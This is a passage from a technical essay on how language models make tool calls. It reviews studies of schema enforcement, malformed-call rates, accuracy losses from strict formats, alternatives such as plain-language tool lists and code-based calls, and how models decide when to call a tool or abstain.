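Even with a supported schema, the guarantee has exceptions. A model may refuse the request on safety grounds or reach its token limit halfway through a call. Anthropic does not guarantee the capitalisation of values chosen from a fixed list, so a harness that requires an exact match can still reject one. With OpenAI's fine-tuned models, strict mode switches off when the model makes several calls in one turn. If a developer leaves out the strict setting, OpenAI's newer Responses API tries to convert the schema for strict mode. When it cannot, it falls back to non-strict mode, which does not guarantee the format.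 The response shows that strict mode is off, but a developer who doesn't check will miss it.

Even when the format is guaranteed, the model still chooses most of the values. A developer can require three capital letters for an airport code, but `XXX` would satisfy that rule. A list of permitted codes would be safer, but OpenAI caps a schema at 1,000 listed values, and several thousand airports have codes. Anthropic doesn't support setting a minimum for a number, so a model could enter −150 euros as the maximum price. OpenAI does support minimums, except for fine-tuned models.

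Strict mode also does not determine whether the model makes a call. In mistral.rs, an open-source program for running models, strict mode constrains only the arguments of a call the model has already chosen to make, according to mistral.rs' *Strict tool calling*. The model can still answer in prose when it should have searched for flights. Developers can force a call with a separate setting, but the model then makes one even when none is needed.

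### When the boundaries fail

Gupta and colleagues found a serious format failure when they tried to reproduce published scores. They ran gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The model solved 42%, although OpenAI had reported 62%.

The server caches the conversation to avoid reprocessing it every turn. The first clue was that, partway through some tasks, the conversation the harness sent back no longer matched the cached copy. The logs contained calls with empty arguments and calls with the text of a control token in the tool name.

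In one task, the model tried to read 41 lines of a file in SymPy, a mathematics library. A stray control token became part of the tool's name, and the harness rejected the call because no such tool existed. The error message did not show the stray token, so the model treated the failure as its own mistake. It tried again but put the call in the channel for reasoning, and the call never ran. It then ran a search instead of trying to read those lines again.

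An error in a tool call also carries over into later turns, because the harness stores the conversation as JSON and the server rebuilds the prompt from it every turn. If a control token has leaked into a tool's name, the rebuilt prompt spells it out as ordinary text, so the model receives different tokens from the ones it generated.

Gupta and colleagues fixed the problem by having the server return an error for a damaged call, so that the harness could request a new response before the bad call entered the conversation. The score rose to 64.6%. They attribute the errors to the server rather than the model, because the errors disappeared when they ran the same model on a corrected version of vLLM, a widely used open-source server. But they also trace the failures to rare token sequences, which become more likely at the high sampling temperature they used, a setting that controls how often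 the software picks less likely tokens. Both explanations could be true if the model occasionally misplaced a control token and the server passed on the damaged call as an ordinary one. Gupta and colleagues do not report what share of calls failed, but the failures lowered the model's score by more than 20 points.

Constraining only the arguments would not have prevented the corrupted names, because the corruption happens before the arguments begin. The grammar would have to cover the header and control tokens too.

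### How often calls are malformed

Published rates of malformed calls vary widely, partly because they measure different things. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* compares Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2 on Moonshot's own service and on vLLM. OpenRouter's *Tool Calling Accuracy* (2025) draws on live requests that OpenRouter forwards from developers to many hosting providers. Verma used items from BFCL and repeated the test five times.

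| Model | Where it ran | Well-formed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot's own service | All 1,286 calls | vLLM |
| Kimi K2 | vLLM, after fixes | 1,007 of 1,325 calls (76%) | vLLM |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Providers on OpenRouter | 99.5% of requests | OpenRouter |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | vLLM, no schema enforced | 100% of calls | Verma |
| Qwen3-8B | vLLM, no schema enforced | 84.5% of calls | Verma |

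Kimi K2 did even worse on vLLM before the fixes, with only 218 valid calls. The model had never started most of the missing calls, because vLLM was leaving out the marker that opens the assistant's turn and the model continued the conversation as plain text. Once vLLM included the marker, the model made about five times as many calls, and the share with errors doubled from 12% to 24%. A model can therefore have a low error rate and still rarely call tools.

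The vLLM post attributes the remaining errors to calls for tools that were not available, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service blocks these calls with constrained decoding, which vLLM's tool calling lacked at the time. The comparison shows that a model's error rate can depend heavily on who hosts it, but it does not isolate the effect of constrained decoding, because Moonshot also cleans up the identifiers of earlier calls before the model receives them. Moonshot now tests other companies' hosting of its models, including how many calls fit their schemas. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that "tool errors compound in agents". If errors are independent, an agent that avoids invalid calls in 99.5% of requests still has about a 39% chance of making at least one over 100 requests.

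The measured rates also depend on how the checker reads and counts calls. Verma excluded a fourth model whose calls appeared valid only 20.5% of the time, because the checker could not read that model's own format. OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* counts a request as failed if any of its calls has invalid JSON, a missing or unknown tool name, or arguments that break the schema. A request with one bad call out of five therefore counts the same as one with five bad calls. The table has no rates for leading models from late 2026, but Ronacher found invented fields in Claude Opus 4.8, which is a reason not to assume that newer models make no such errors.

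### What a valid format is worth

Suppose a mask guaranteed the 24 structural tokens in the previous section's 30-token call, but each of the six deciding tokens still had a 0.8 chance of being right. The chance of a completely right call would rise only from 25.6% to 26.2%.

Verma's results show the same limit. With the schema enforced, every call from Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B had a valid format, but only 55% to 58% of answers matched BFCL's reference. Enforcement did not improve the accuracy of Llama and Mistral, whose format was already valid. It raised Qwen's accuracy from 52.0% to 57.5%, probably because some of its calls had the right content but couldn't be read without enforcement. A strict schema for `search_flights` would also accept a search for the wrong day or with the wrong price limit.

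## Does a strict format make the model's answers worse?

A mask can guarantee a readable call, but that would be a bad bargain if the model then chose worse values. Researchers call a loss of this kind the format tax. Lee and colleagues define it as

format tax = accuracy with free-form answers − accuracy when a format is required

The loss could come from the request for a format, because a model that has to answer in JSON must solve the problem and write the JSON at the same time. It could also come from the constraint, a mask that removes tokens while the model is writing. To separate the two, researchers test the same model with free-form answers, with a request for JSON in the prompt, and with the same request plus the mask. The drop from the first score to the second comes from the request, and any further drop comes from the constraint.

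### The request or the constraint?

Lee and colleagues ran this comparison on six open models, which anyone can download, and four closed ones. The models answered in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX on competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate science questions (GPQA), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and writing tasks. On all the tasks except writing, the request lowered the open models' accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Accuracy changed significantly in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those the request alone was enough to change it. Three of the closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, were no less accurate on average when asked for a format.

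Verma found the opposite pattern on 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form answers | 83.9% | 73.8% | 90.9% |
| JSON requested | 80.5% | 79.5% | 95.1% |
| JSON enforced | 55.2% | 75.1% | 93.9% |
| Cost of the request (points) | 3.4 | −5.7 | −4.2 |
| Cost of the constraint (points) | 25.3 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

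Two of the three models had a negative loss, meaning they did better when asked for JSON. Verma concludes that the loss comes from the constraint and that its size has to be measured for each model. The gpt-oss figures are noisy, so most of the evidence for a large loss comes from Llama.

Nguyen and colleagues disagree with Verma about the constraint. They tested eleven open models on GSM8K, recent competition mathematics (AIME 2026) and joining the last letters of four or eight names. They found that a mask matched or improved accuracy as long as the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that how much a strict format worsens answers depends on how close a task is to the limit of what the model can do, but did not test masks of this kind.

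### Why the results disagree

The first two studies both tested Qwen3-8B, so differences between models cannot fully explain why their results differ. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, asking for JSON lowered the model's score by 9.1 points on MATH-500, 7.6 on GPQA and 8.3 on ZebraLogic. In Verma's test, its score rose by 4.2 points. Neither study used the model's thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before the answer.

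The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of this. On GSM8K, Fan found that JSON raised or lowered the scores of four closed models by at most four points. On 100 of the hardest problems in MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes, a long JSON schema lowered the scores of GPT-4o-mini by 28 points, GPT-4o by 12 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 36. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost less than one point. But when Fan later repeated the test with the long schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in an earlier batch. Fan attributes the drop to changes on the provider's side. That may be right, but the drop still weakens the evidence that strong models are immune.

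The wording of the request matters too. Haiku lost 36 points in Fan's test and nothing in the test by Lee and colleagues, who used a simple schema with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Fan's long schema had 1,774 characters and required separate fields for the known values, the approach, each step, its verification and more. With a short schema and a single reasoning field, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly above its free-form score of 86.0% in the same batch. Much of the loss from the long schema came from the token limit. Almost half of Haiku's JSON answers reached the limit of 2,048 tokens and were cut off. With a limit of 8,192, the loss shrank from 36 points to about 5.

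None of GPT-4o-mini's answers were cut off, so the token limit does not explain its drop in accuracy. Fan also tested it with a prompt that asked for the same detailed analysis as the JSON prompt, but in ordinary prose. Its accuracy was 62.3% with a brief free-form prompt, 53.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 34.3% with JSON. About 9 points of the 28-point drop came from the longer instructions and about 19 from the format.

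Scoring can change the results just as much. Verma scored the same Qwen3-8B answers to GSM8K with three rules for finding the final number, and accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%. A request for JSON makes the final answer easier to find, which may partly explain why two models seemed to improve. Verma's first measurement of Qwen3-8B's free-form accuracy was 27.2%, far below the roughly 92% it normally scores, because thinking mode was on and most answers hit the token limit before they reached a number.

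Lee and colleagues tried to give credit for correct answers even when the format was broken. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if a program could not extract it. The effect of this choice can be estimated from the figures that Lee and colleagues report for open models:

| | JSON or another format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a valid format | 55.7% | 92.2% |
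| Correct answers, whatever the format | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Correct and valid, if the two are independent | about 32% | about 51% |

The mask lowers the score by 1.6 points under lenient scoring, but would raise it by roughly 19 if the same outputs were scored strictly. The independence assumption is crude, but the estimate shows how two careful studies could reach opposite conclusions about the same behaviour. Strict scoring is usually more relevant for tool calls, because a harness must be able to parse a call before running it.

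Nguyen and colleagues also prove that a mask cannot lower expected accuracy, but their proof assumes that the reasoning is fixed, that only the final answer is masked, and that the correct answer satisfies the constraint. The result then follows because masking never makes a valid output less likely. If the reasoning itself has to go inside the JSON, the mask can change it, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that accuracy could then rise or fall.

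Even where the proof applies, the remaining mistakes can become harder to catch. In the London example, the harness could have rejected the invalid codes, but masking turned them into valid requests for flights from Lisbon.

Part of the benefit that Nguyen and colleagues measured came from including more information about the answer in the schema. For the task with eight names, their schema allowed only answers of exactly eight letters. Such restrictions raised scores by up to 17.4 points and helped more consistently than enforcing the format alone. A tool schema can include similar information, for instance by listing the airports that an airline serves.

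None of this fully explains Llama's 25.3-point loss. Verma does not print the schema, but it probably left room for written steps, because Qwen3-8B scored 93.9% under the same schema and an 8B model is unlikely to do that well on GSM8K without writing any. Perhaps Llama lost points because it did not write its steps in a text field, as Qwen may have done.

A mask can cause one model to fail but not similar models. When Lee and colleagues enforced XML, GPT-5.4-nano fell by 59 points on MATH-500 because it filled the answer field with phrases about how to proceed instead of solving the problem. The older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and mask. GPT-5.4-nano didn't have this problem with enforced JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it mainly on that format. So a constraint seems to do little harm on average, but a developer can't assume this will hold for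 a particular model.

### Room to reason before the call

Language models solve hard problems partly by writing out intermediate steps, since each new token can draw on everything already written. A format that leaves no place for those steps therefore removes part of the computation. Fan shows how large the effect can be by making GPT-4o-mini submit its answers to the 100 hard mathematics problems in four ways:

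| How the model had to answer | Correct | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, with steps | 60% | 752 |
| OpenAI's JSON mode | 51% | 436 |
| JSON with the long schema | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

Under forced function calling, which makes the model call a tool in its next response, GPT-4o-mini wrote the arguments without any working before them. The nine-point drop in JSON mode could be due to chance, but the drop to 10% could not.

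Despite the 10% score, tool calls do not necessarily make models worse at mathematics. When Fan made the call optional, GPT-4o-mini used the tool on only 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%. GPT-4o wrote text and a call together on 70 problems and also scored 57%, close to its 56% in free text. Claude Haiku 4.5, which could write text before its call, scored 88% with the tool and 87% without it.

A schema can have the same effect as a forced call. When Fan asked GPT-4o for JSON with only an answer field, its score fell from 56.3% to 17.0%. With a reasoning field added, it scored 58.7%. The other three models lost little or nothing with the answer-only schema, perhaps because they wrote their steps outside the JSON, which is possible when the format is requested but not enforced.

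Fan proposes that reasoning and formatting compete for a limited capacity, so models with capacity to spare lose nothing. This fits the results but is hard to test, because nobody can measure spare capacity directly. Sonnet and Haiku had nearly the same free-form accuracy, so accuracy did not predict which of them would do worse with a strict format. Fan points instead to the length of their working. On problems that both solved, Sonnet needed a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. A simpler explanation, which covers many of the same cases, is that a format can cut the working short, and this does the most harm to models that need long working. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of formatted answers were shorter than the free-form ones, and that correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length had changed most.

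The models that lost most are also old or small by the standards of late 2026. Fan tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 AIME problems. It scored 96.2% without JSON and 91.0% with it, a difference of seven problems that could be chance. With extended thinking on, it scored 94.7% in JSON.

### What carries over to tool calls

Most of these experiments test models on mathematics, science or logic problems, with responses in JSON. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling, where the format is part of what makes the output correct. An answer to a mathematics problem is equally good in prose, but the airline's database cannot search for flights without an airport code and a date.

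Many tool calls also need very little reasoning, so a strict format has little to disrupt. The original request for a flight from Lisbon to Berlin is one example. Verma's BFCL results are consistent with this. Enforcing the format did not change the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's already valid calls, although it had lowered the same model's GSM8K score by 25.3 points.

Suppose the traveller asks to fly on the Friday after the second Tuesday in March and gives the budget in dollars. The model has to work out the date and convert the budget before it writes either value. If the harness forces an immediate call, the model must produce `2027-03-12` without writing out any steps first, much as GPT-4o-mini had to produce its mathematics answers. The loss of accuracy from a strict format is therefore likely to be close to zero for simple calls and to grow with the amount of working that the arguments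 need. None of these four studies measured that directly.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

The most direct remedy is to let the model reason before the call. In their experiments with thinking mode, Lee and colleagues applied the mask only after the reasoning ended. Without thinking, a required format lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 5 points on GPQA, 8 on MATH-500 and 11 on ZebraLogic. With thinking, its formatted answers scored one or two points higher than its free-form answers on all three. Across the open models, thinking improved formatted answers by an average of 9.2 points, but it made them significantly worse in 11 of 72 comparisons, mostly on the logic puzzles. Thinking did not help with writing, where a request for LaTeX made the prose worse even when Lee and colleagues removed the commands before judging it.

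Alternatively, the model can answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format in a second pass. This raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average, with significant losses in only 2 of 72 comparisons. It is safer but takes two calls to the model and roughly twice as many tokens. For the traveller, the model would work out the date, 12 March 2027, in the first pass and copy it into `search_flights` in the second.

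A model can also do both steps in one response. Fan asked models to reason in prose and then write the JSON below it. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.7% this way, compared with 37.4% when it reasoned inside the long schema and 59.6% in free text. Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss, rising from 54.3% to 82.0%.

Developers can still use a mask for the part that software has to read. In the last-letter task with four names, Nguyen and colleagues had a second model extract the answer from free reasoning. Masking that extraction step raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for the six Qwen models they report in detail. Forcing a style of reasoning was less reliable. Making every answer begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped on mathematics but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's AIME score by 6.6 points.

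### Choosing tools in plain language

Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, had the model choose tools without writing JSON. Their prompt describes the tools in ordinary language. The model first writes out some brief thinking, then lists every tool with YES or NO beside it. A simple program reads the list and runs the chosen tools, and the reply to the user is written in a separate step.

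They compared this with each provider's normal tool calling in 6,400 trials across ten models, set in customer service and mental health support. The share of trials in which the model chose exactly the right set of tools rose from 69.1% to 87.5%. Open models improved by 26.1 points and closed models by 10.6.

| Model | Normal tool calling | YES/NO list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 94% |
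| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38% | 72% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 90% |

The experiment does not show that JSON caused the difference, because the new prompt also told the model to think first, made it consider every tool in turn, and separated the choice of tools from the reply. The thinking instruction probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since GPT-5 and a Qwen model built for reasoning also improved. Going through every tool may matter more. Johnson and colleagues found that normal tool calling failed more often when a message needed several tools, and a model that has to write YES or NO beside each tool can't skip one. A JSON list of true and false values would have the same advantage, but they did not test one.

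The open models may have gained partly because a plain-text list avoids the host's tool-calling software and any faults in it. Johnson and colleagues ran these models through a hosting company, Together AI, and vLLM's tests of Kimi K2 showed that the same model can make far fewer valid calls on one host than on another.

None of the tools had arguments, so the method also leaves out the part of a call that takes the most precision. A model that wrote YES beside `search_flights` would still have to supply two airport codes, a date and a price in a form that software accepts. Each of the two settings also had only 16 user messages.

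### Writing calls as program code

Programmatic tool calling keeps the arguments but replaces JSON calls with a program. The harness gives the model a Python function for each tool, and the model writes a script that uses them. A traveller with flexible dates might lead to this:

```python
from stubs import search_flights

for day in ("2027-03-11", "2027-03-12", "2027-03-13"):
    print(search_flights(origin="LIS", destination="BER",
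                         date=day, max_price=150))
```

Models have trained on and generated a lot of code, so tool calls written as code may be more familiar to them than calls in a provider's JSON format. In code, a loop can also replace three nearly identical calls.

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared the two formats on 309 BFCL items with 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Code did as well as JSON or better for 11 of them. These are some of the results:

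| Model | JSON calls | Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 87.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |

The last three models did so much worse with code that the average over all 14 slightly favours JSON, by 78.6% to 77.0%. Without them, code leads by 82.3% to 78.0%. All three wrote the characters `\n` in their scripts where a line break belonged, so Python rejected any script longer than one line, even though the prompt had warned against this.

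The mistake shows that JSON was still involved. Each model sent its script as one long text argument in an ordinary tool call, where line breaks have to be escaped. The three models probably escaped them one time too many. Using code removes the need for a separate JSON object for every tool, but it depends more on correct escaping, which is where long arguments already tend to fail.

Patel and colleagues conclude that success with code depends on which generation a model belongs to. The results fit that only loosely, because GPT-5.4-mini failed while GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, released seven months earlier, did not. Part of the GPT-5.6 models' gains may reflect something unusual about how they handled the JSON version of the test, where they scored lower than GPT-4o, a much older model.

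Code had its clearest advantage over JSON when a request needed very many independent calls. Claude Sonnet 5 made every required JSON call when a request needed up to 70. At 72 it succeeded in 75% of trials, and at 100 it never made them all. With code it completed all 100. GPT-5.6-Sol made 100 JSON calls without trouble, so not every model has this limit.

The results are harder to interpret for calls that build on one another. On 52 such tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 80.8% with JSON to 96.2% with code, while GPT-4.1 fell from 98.1% to 40.4% because of its line breaks. But the functions in this test only returned their own arguments. In one task, the model had to find the circumference of a circle and use it as the side of a square, and its script calculated the circumference itself instead of taking it from the first tool. A script can't calculate a flight's booking code, which only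 the airline's system can supply.

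## How can a valid call still be wrong?

A schema check never compares a call with the traveller's request, so at least six kinds of error get through it:

| Error | A valid `search_flights` call that shows it |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The traveller asks whether a flight they have booked is on time, and the model searches for new flights instead of calling `flight_status` |
| Wrong value | `"date": "2027-03-21"` when the traveller said 12 March |
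| Right value in the wrong form | `"origin": "Lisbon"`, which is a string, as the schema demands, but not an airport code |
| Unmet precondition | The airline has not yet opened sales for that date |
| Unrequested call | The traveller wants a one-way flight, and the model also searches for a flight back |
| Call in place of a question or an answer | The traveller gave no date, and the model searches for tomorrow |

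A list of permitted codes would stop "Lisbon", but often the rule appears only in the tool's description. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stock-price tool that takes a string. The description specifies a ticker such as `AAPL`, so `Apple Inc.` is the right company in the wrong form. The Gecko system lets a model try its calls on simulated tools before using the real ones. Its fixed rules caught every schema error in a set of BFCL calls. For errors like the company name, it uses a second language model to compare the call with the description and the request. The three models tested in this role caught 63% to 71% of such errors.

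A second model can also miss a wrong value. In *LangChain4j Decision Models*, the developer Markus Eisele (2026) describes having a small local model review refund calls before a program ran them. One test request was to refund exactly 19 cents, but the proposed call contained 1900 in a field named `amountCents`. The model gave the call an alignment score of 0.936, above the threshold of 0.90, so the program accepted a refund of €19. One example doesn't show how often this happens. But the rest of the call was right, including the tool and the order number, which is probably typical of wrong values that are hard to spot.

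When a valid call fails because a precondition isn't met, the fault may lie outside the model. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 40 open-source programs in which a model operates a screen through tools for clicking and typing. In one program, the model tried to send a WhatsApp greeting by clicking where it saw the send button, but the program's own status window covered the button and received the click, so the message wasn't sent. A third of the programs had tools that failed to check such preconditions. Of the 335 failures they confirmed, 119 led to wrong behaviour without an error that stopped the program. They classify these as defects of the tools, which seems right, because training a model on correct calls would not enable it to detect an invisible window in the way.

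### What remains once the format is right

Enforcing the format of tool calls doesn't necessarily make more of them correct. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan and colleagues constrained their 500M-parameter model with a grammar that allowed only real tool names and argument names but left the values free. The rate of invented arguments fell from 3.8% to zero, but the share of calls that exactly matched the reference stayed at 38.5%. On balance, the calls that the grammar repaired were still wrong for some other reason. The remaining errors were valid calls to the wrong tool and values in a different form from the reference, such as `us` for `US`. Some of these differences in form may be harmless, since a database that ignores capitals would return the same rows for both.

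A model of that size makes many mistakes that larger ones don't, but Verma's BFCL experiment supports the same conclusion. Enforcing the schema helped only Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three models that had made invalid calls. It raised validity by 15.5 points but accuracy by only 5.5. With 200 answers per model, that means about 31 more valid calls and 11 more correct ones. If enforcement left the other calls unchanged, about 35% of the newly valid calls were correct, compared with 62% of those that were valid from the start. Qwen3-8B seems to break the format more often on requests that it would get wrong anyway.

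A schema can also help before anything enforces it, by telling the model precisely what a tool accepts. Sigdel and Baral (2026) tested this in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* by giving a model the same facts about its tools in three forms: prose, JSON schemas, and JSON schemas with detailed messages after each invalid call. The model had to diagnose software faults from logs, settings and code within 3 to 12 steps. Sigdel and Baral separated calls that broke the schema from valid calls that could not run, for instance because a file did not exist. They also counted semantic misuse, meaning valid calls that fitted none of the acceptable routes to a solution.

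| Average count | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that could not run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that did not help | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Semantic misuse tripled with schemas, probably because the model was making poor choices with prose too, and the schemas turned some of them from invalid calls into valid ones. Only a valid call can count as semantic misuse, so the count can rise when more calls are valid, even if the model's choices are no worse. If no call falls into two rows, the total number of bad calls barely changed, from 6.86 with prose to 6.75 with schemas.

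This pilot tested one very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, on eight tasks, and the model solved none of them. The pilot therefore cannot show whether schemas help a capable model finish its work. The detailed messages may have made no difference only because the model was too weak to use them.

Stronger models rarely break a schema, so they differ almost entirely in the content of their calls. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) reports a test of six models from the Gemma, Gemini, DeepSeek, GPT and Kimi families as assistants that explain medical predictions. All six met the required schema in essentially every case, but their joint goal accuracy, which requires the whole interpretation of a request to be right, ranged from 72.0% to 89.8%. They differed in how well they recognised the user's intent, the values they filled in and how often they made a call the user did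 not need.

### Abstention as a decision of its own

Deciding whether to call a tool is a separate skill from writing the call. BFCL tests it with irrelevance items, in which none of the tools on offer can serve the request and the right response is to make no call. Verma ran these items alongside ordinary ones:

| Model | Correct call when a tool fits | No call when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 91.5% |
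| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.5% | 46.0% |

Llama and Mistral were almost equally good at writing calls, but Mistral called a tool on more than half of the requests that no tool could serve. A developer who compared only their call-writing scores would miss this difference.

Abstention scores can also mislead when read alone, because a model that never calls a tool gets full marks. Verma excluded one model whose calls the checker could not parse. That model would have ranked first with 97.5%, because the checker counted those calls as abstentions.

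Something close to this happened to the 500M-parameter model during training. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan and colleagues first trained it mainly on single calls, and it called tools far too readily. They then added multi-turn conversations, in which the assistant often writes ordinary text:

| Training data | Correct call on simple requests | No call when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly single calls | 22.7% | 15.3% |
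| 21% multi-turn conversations | 0.7% | 90.7% |
| Multi-turn conversations only | 0.0% | 95.3% |

They suggest that the summaries in these conversations taught the model that its turn is usually text, but not how to tell a suitable tool from an unsuitable one. The figures support this, since a model that had learned the distinction would have kept calling tools on simple requests. For practical use, they force a call whenever tools are available, so the model can no longer decline to call one.

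Large models face a less stark choice. On one set of BFCL items, Zhang and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 78.0% on simple calls and 92.9% on irrelevance. Gemini 3 Pro showed the opposite pattern, with 94.5% and 82.5%. This is only weak evidence of a trade-off, because GPT-5's lower score on simple calls may have causes other than caution.

Rehearsal in Gecko improved models' ability both to make correct calls and to recognize when no call would help. The model first tries its calls on simulated tools, a second model judges whether they met the request, and a successful plan goes into the prompt for the real attempt. Gemini 3 Pro's scores rose to 97.0% on simple calls and 94.2% on irrelevance, and GPT-4o also improved on both. On items from real users, Gemini's irrelevance score rose from 73.2% to 89.6%, while its score on simple calls fell by less than two points. Testing whether a call would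 help can therefore reduce both unnecessary and missed calls, although the rehearsal takes extra time and computation.

### Confident calls to tools that don't fit

A safeguard that blocks calls when the model is unsure will miss many unsuitable ones, because models often make them with low uncertainty. In an example from *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for the area of a triangle, but the only available tool calculated body-mass index. Gemma-3-4B called it anyway and entered the triangle's height as a person's height. The model's uncertainty was too low to flag the call.

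Malagnino and colleagues looked for a better signal inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which can be treated as points in a space where some directions correspond to meanings. They constructed a direction that runs from words such as "relevant" and "available" towards "irrelevant" and "unavailable". For each call, they measured how far the model's state just before its answer lay in that direction, and combined this with measures of uncertainty.

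The method was tested on BFCL with 14 setups of Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models, and every method compared had to let 95% of the needed calls through. Filtering by uncertainty about the output tokens stopped 35% of the unsuitable calls, and filtering by the combined measure stopped 52%. So when a model makes an unsuitable call, it often has some internal sign that the tool doesn't fit but makes the call anyway. This suggests a problem with how training shaped the decision, at least as much as a failure to understand the tool. However, the signal is far from complete. On another test, MetaTool, the combined measure caught only 17% of the unsuitable calls.

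### When2Call and what one accuracy figure hides

On BFCL's irrelevance items, a model can either call a tool or not. *When2Call* (Ross, 2025), a test from NVIDIA, has four options: call a tool, ask for missing information, say that the tools cannot answer the question, or answer directly. A direct answer is always wrong because the questions require a tool, and the model would have to make the answer up. In a sample of 1,000 items described in *When Top-K Misses the Decision* (2026), the right choice was to call a tool for 329, to ask for missing information for 289, and to say that the tools were not enough for 382, so a model that always called a tool would score 33%.

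Even on this test, two models can earn nearly the same score with opposite faults. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on items that need a call and its accuracy on items that don't. Guessing gives 0.5. Gemma-2-9b scored 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini 0.64, but Gemma rarely called a tool, even when it should have, while Phi called one on most items, including many where it shouldn't have.

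To separate the two faults, Dong and colleagues use signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. Let H be the share of items needing a call on which the model calls, and F the share of the other items on which it also calls. The function z turns a share into a distance on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

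criterion: c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Sensitivity measures how well the model tells the two kinds of item apart. The criterion measures how much it takes to make the model call, and a positive value means that it is reluctant. Two invented models show the difference:

| | Calls when needed (H) | Calls when not needed (F) | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant model | 50% | 10% | 70% | 1.28 | +0.64 |
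| Eager model | 90% | 50% | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

The model that searches too rarely would fail to run a search for half of the travellers who asked for one, while the model that searches too often would run one for half of the people who only had a question about baggage. Training the first to search more and the second to search less would not help either model tell the two kinds of request apart.

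Dong and colleagues showed that the criterion is fairly easy to move. They added a direction to the activations of five open models, without retraining them, and ran When2Call again:

| Model | Call rate before | Call rate after | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 24% | 29% | +0.2 |
| Mistral-24B | 37% | 55% | −3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% | 50% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 60% | −2.2 |
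| Phi-4 | 57% | 59% | −3.8 |

All five models called tools more often, but none became noticeably more accurate. Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 already called tools readily, so pushing them to call more made them worse.

On a separate test that Dong and colleagues built from questions about physical situations, larger models within a family generally had higher sensitivity. The criterion depended much less on size. Two releases of Mistral-Small both have 24 billion parameters, but one leaned towards calling a tool and the other leaned against it. Scale therefore seems to help models recognise when a tool is needed, while their readiness to call one seems to depend more on how their developers trained them.

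When2Call remains in use. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis gives it a weight of 10% in version 2.1 of its Decision Index, which mainly compares models built to choose from a fixed set of options. The index takes confidence into account. If a model gives its choice a probability p, and r is 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, the score for the item is

50 × (1 + r − (p − r)²)

A wrong choice earns 9.5 points out of 100 at 90% confidence and 37.5 at 50% confidence. This scoring suits tool calls well because a harness can hold back an uncertain call and ask the user, but has no basis for stopping a confident one.

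### Wrong decisions that still pass

In a longer conversation, a model can make the wrong decision and still pass the test. Two of BFCL's four multi-turn categories are meant to check abstention. In one, the user leaves out a necessary value, so the model should ask for it. In the other, the harness withholds a necessary tool, so the model should say that it cannot do the task. The next turn supplies the missing value or tool. BFCL's checker skips turns where the reference has no call, so it does not record how the model responded before then.

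In *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) classified each response as a call, a question, a refusal or a request for confirmation. They then measured the share of conversations in which the model gave the appropriate kind of response at least once, and compared it with BFCL's pass rate.

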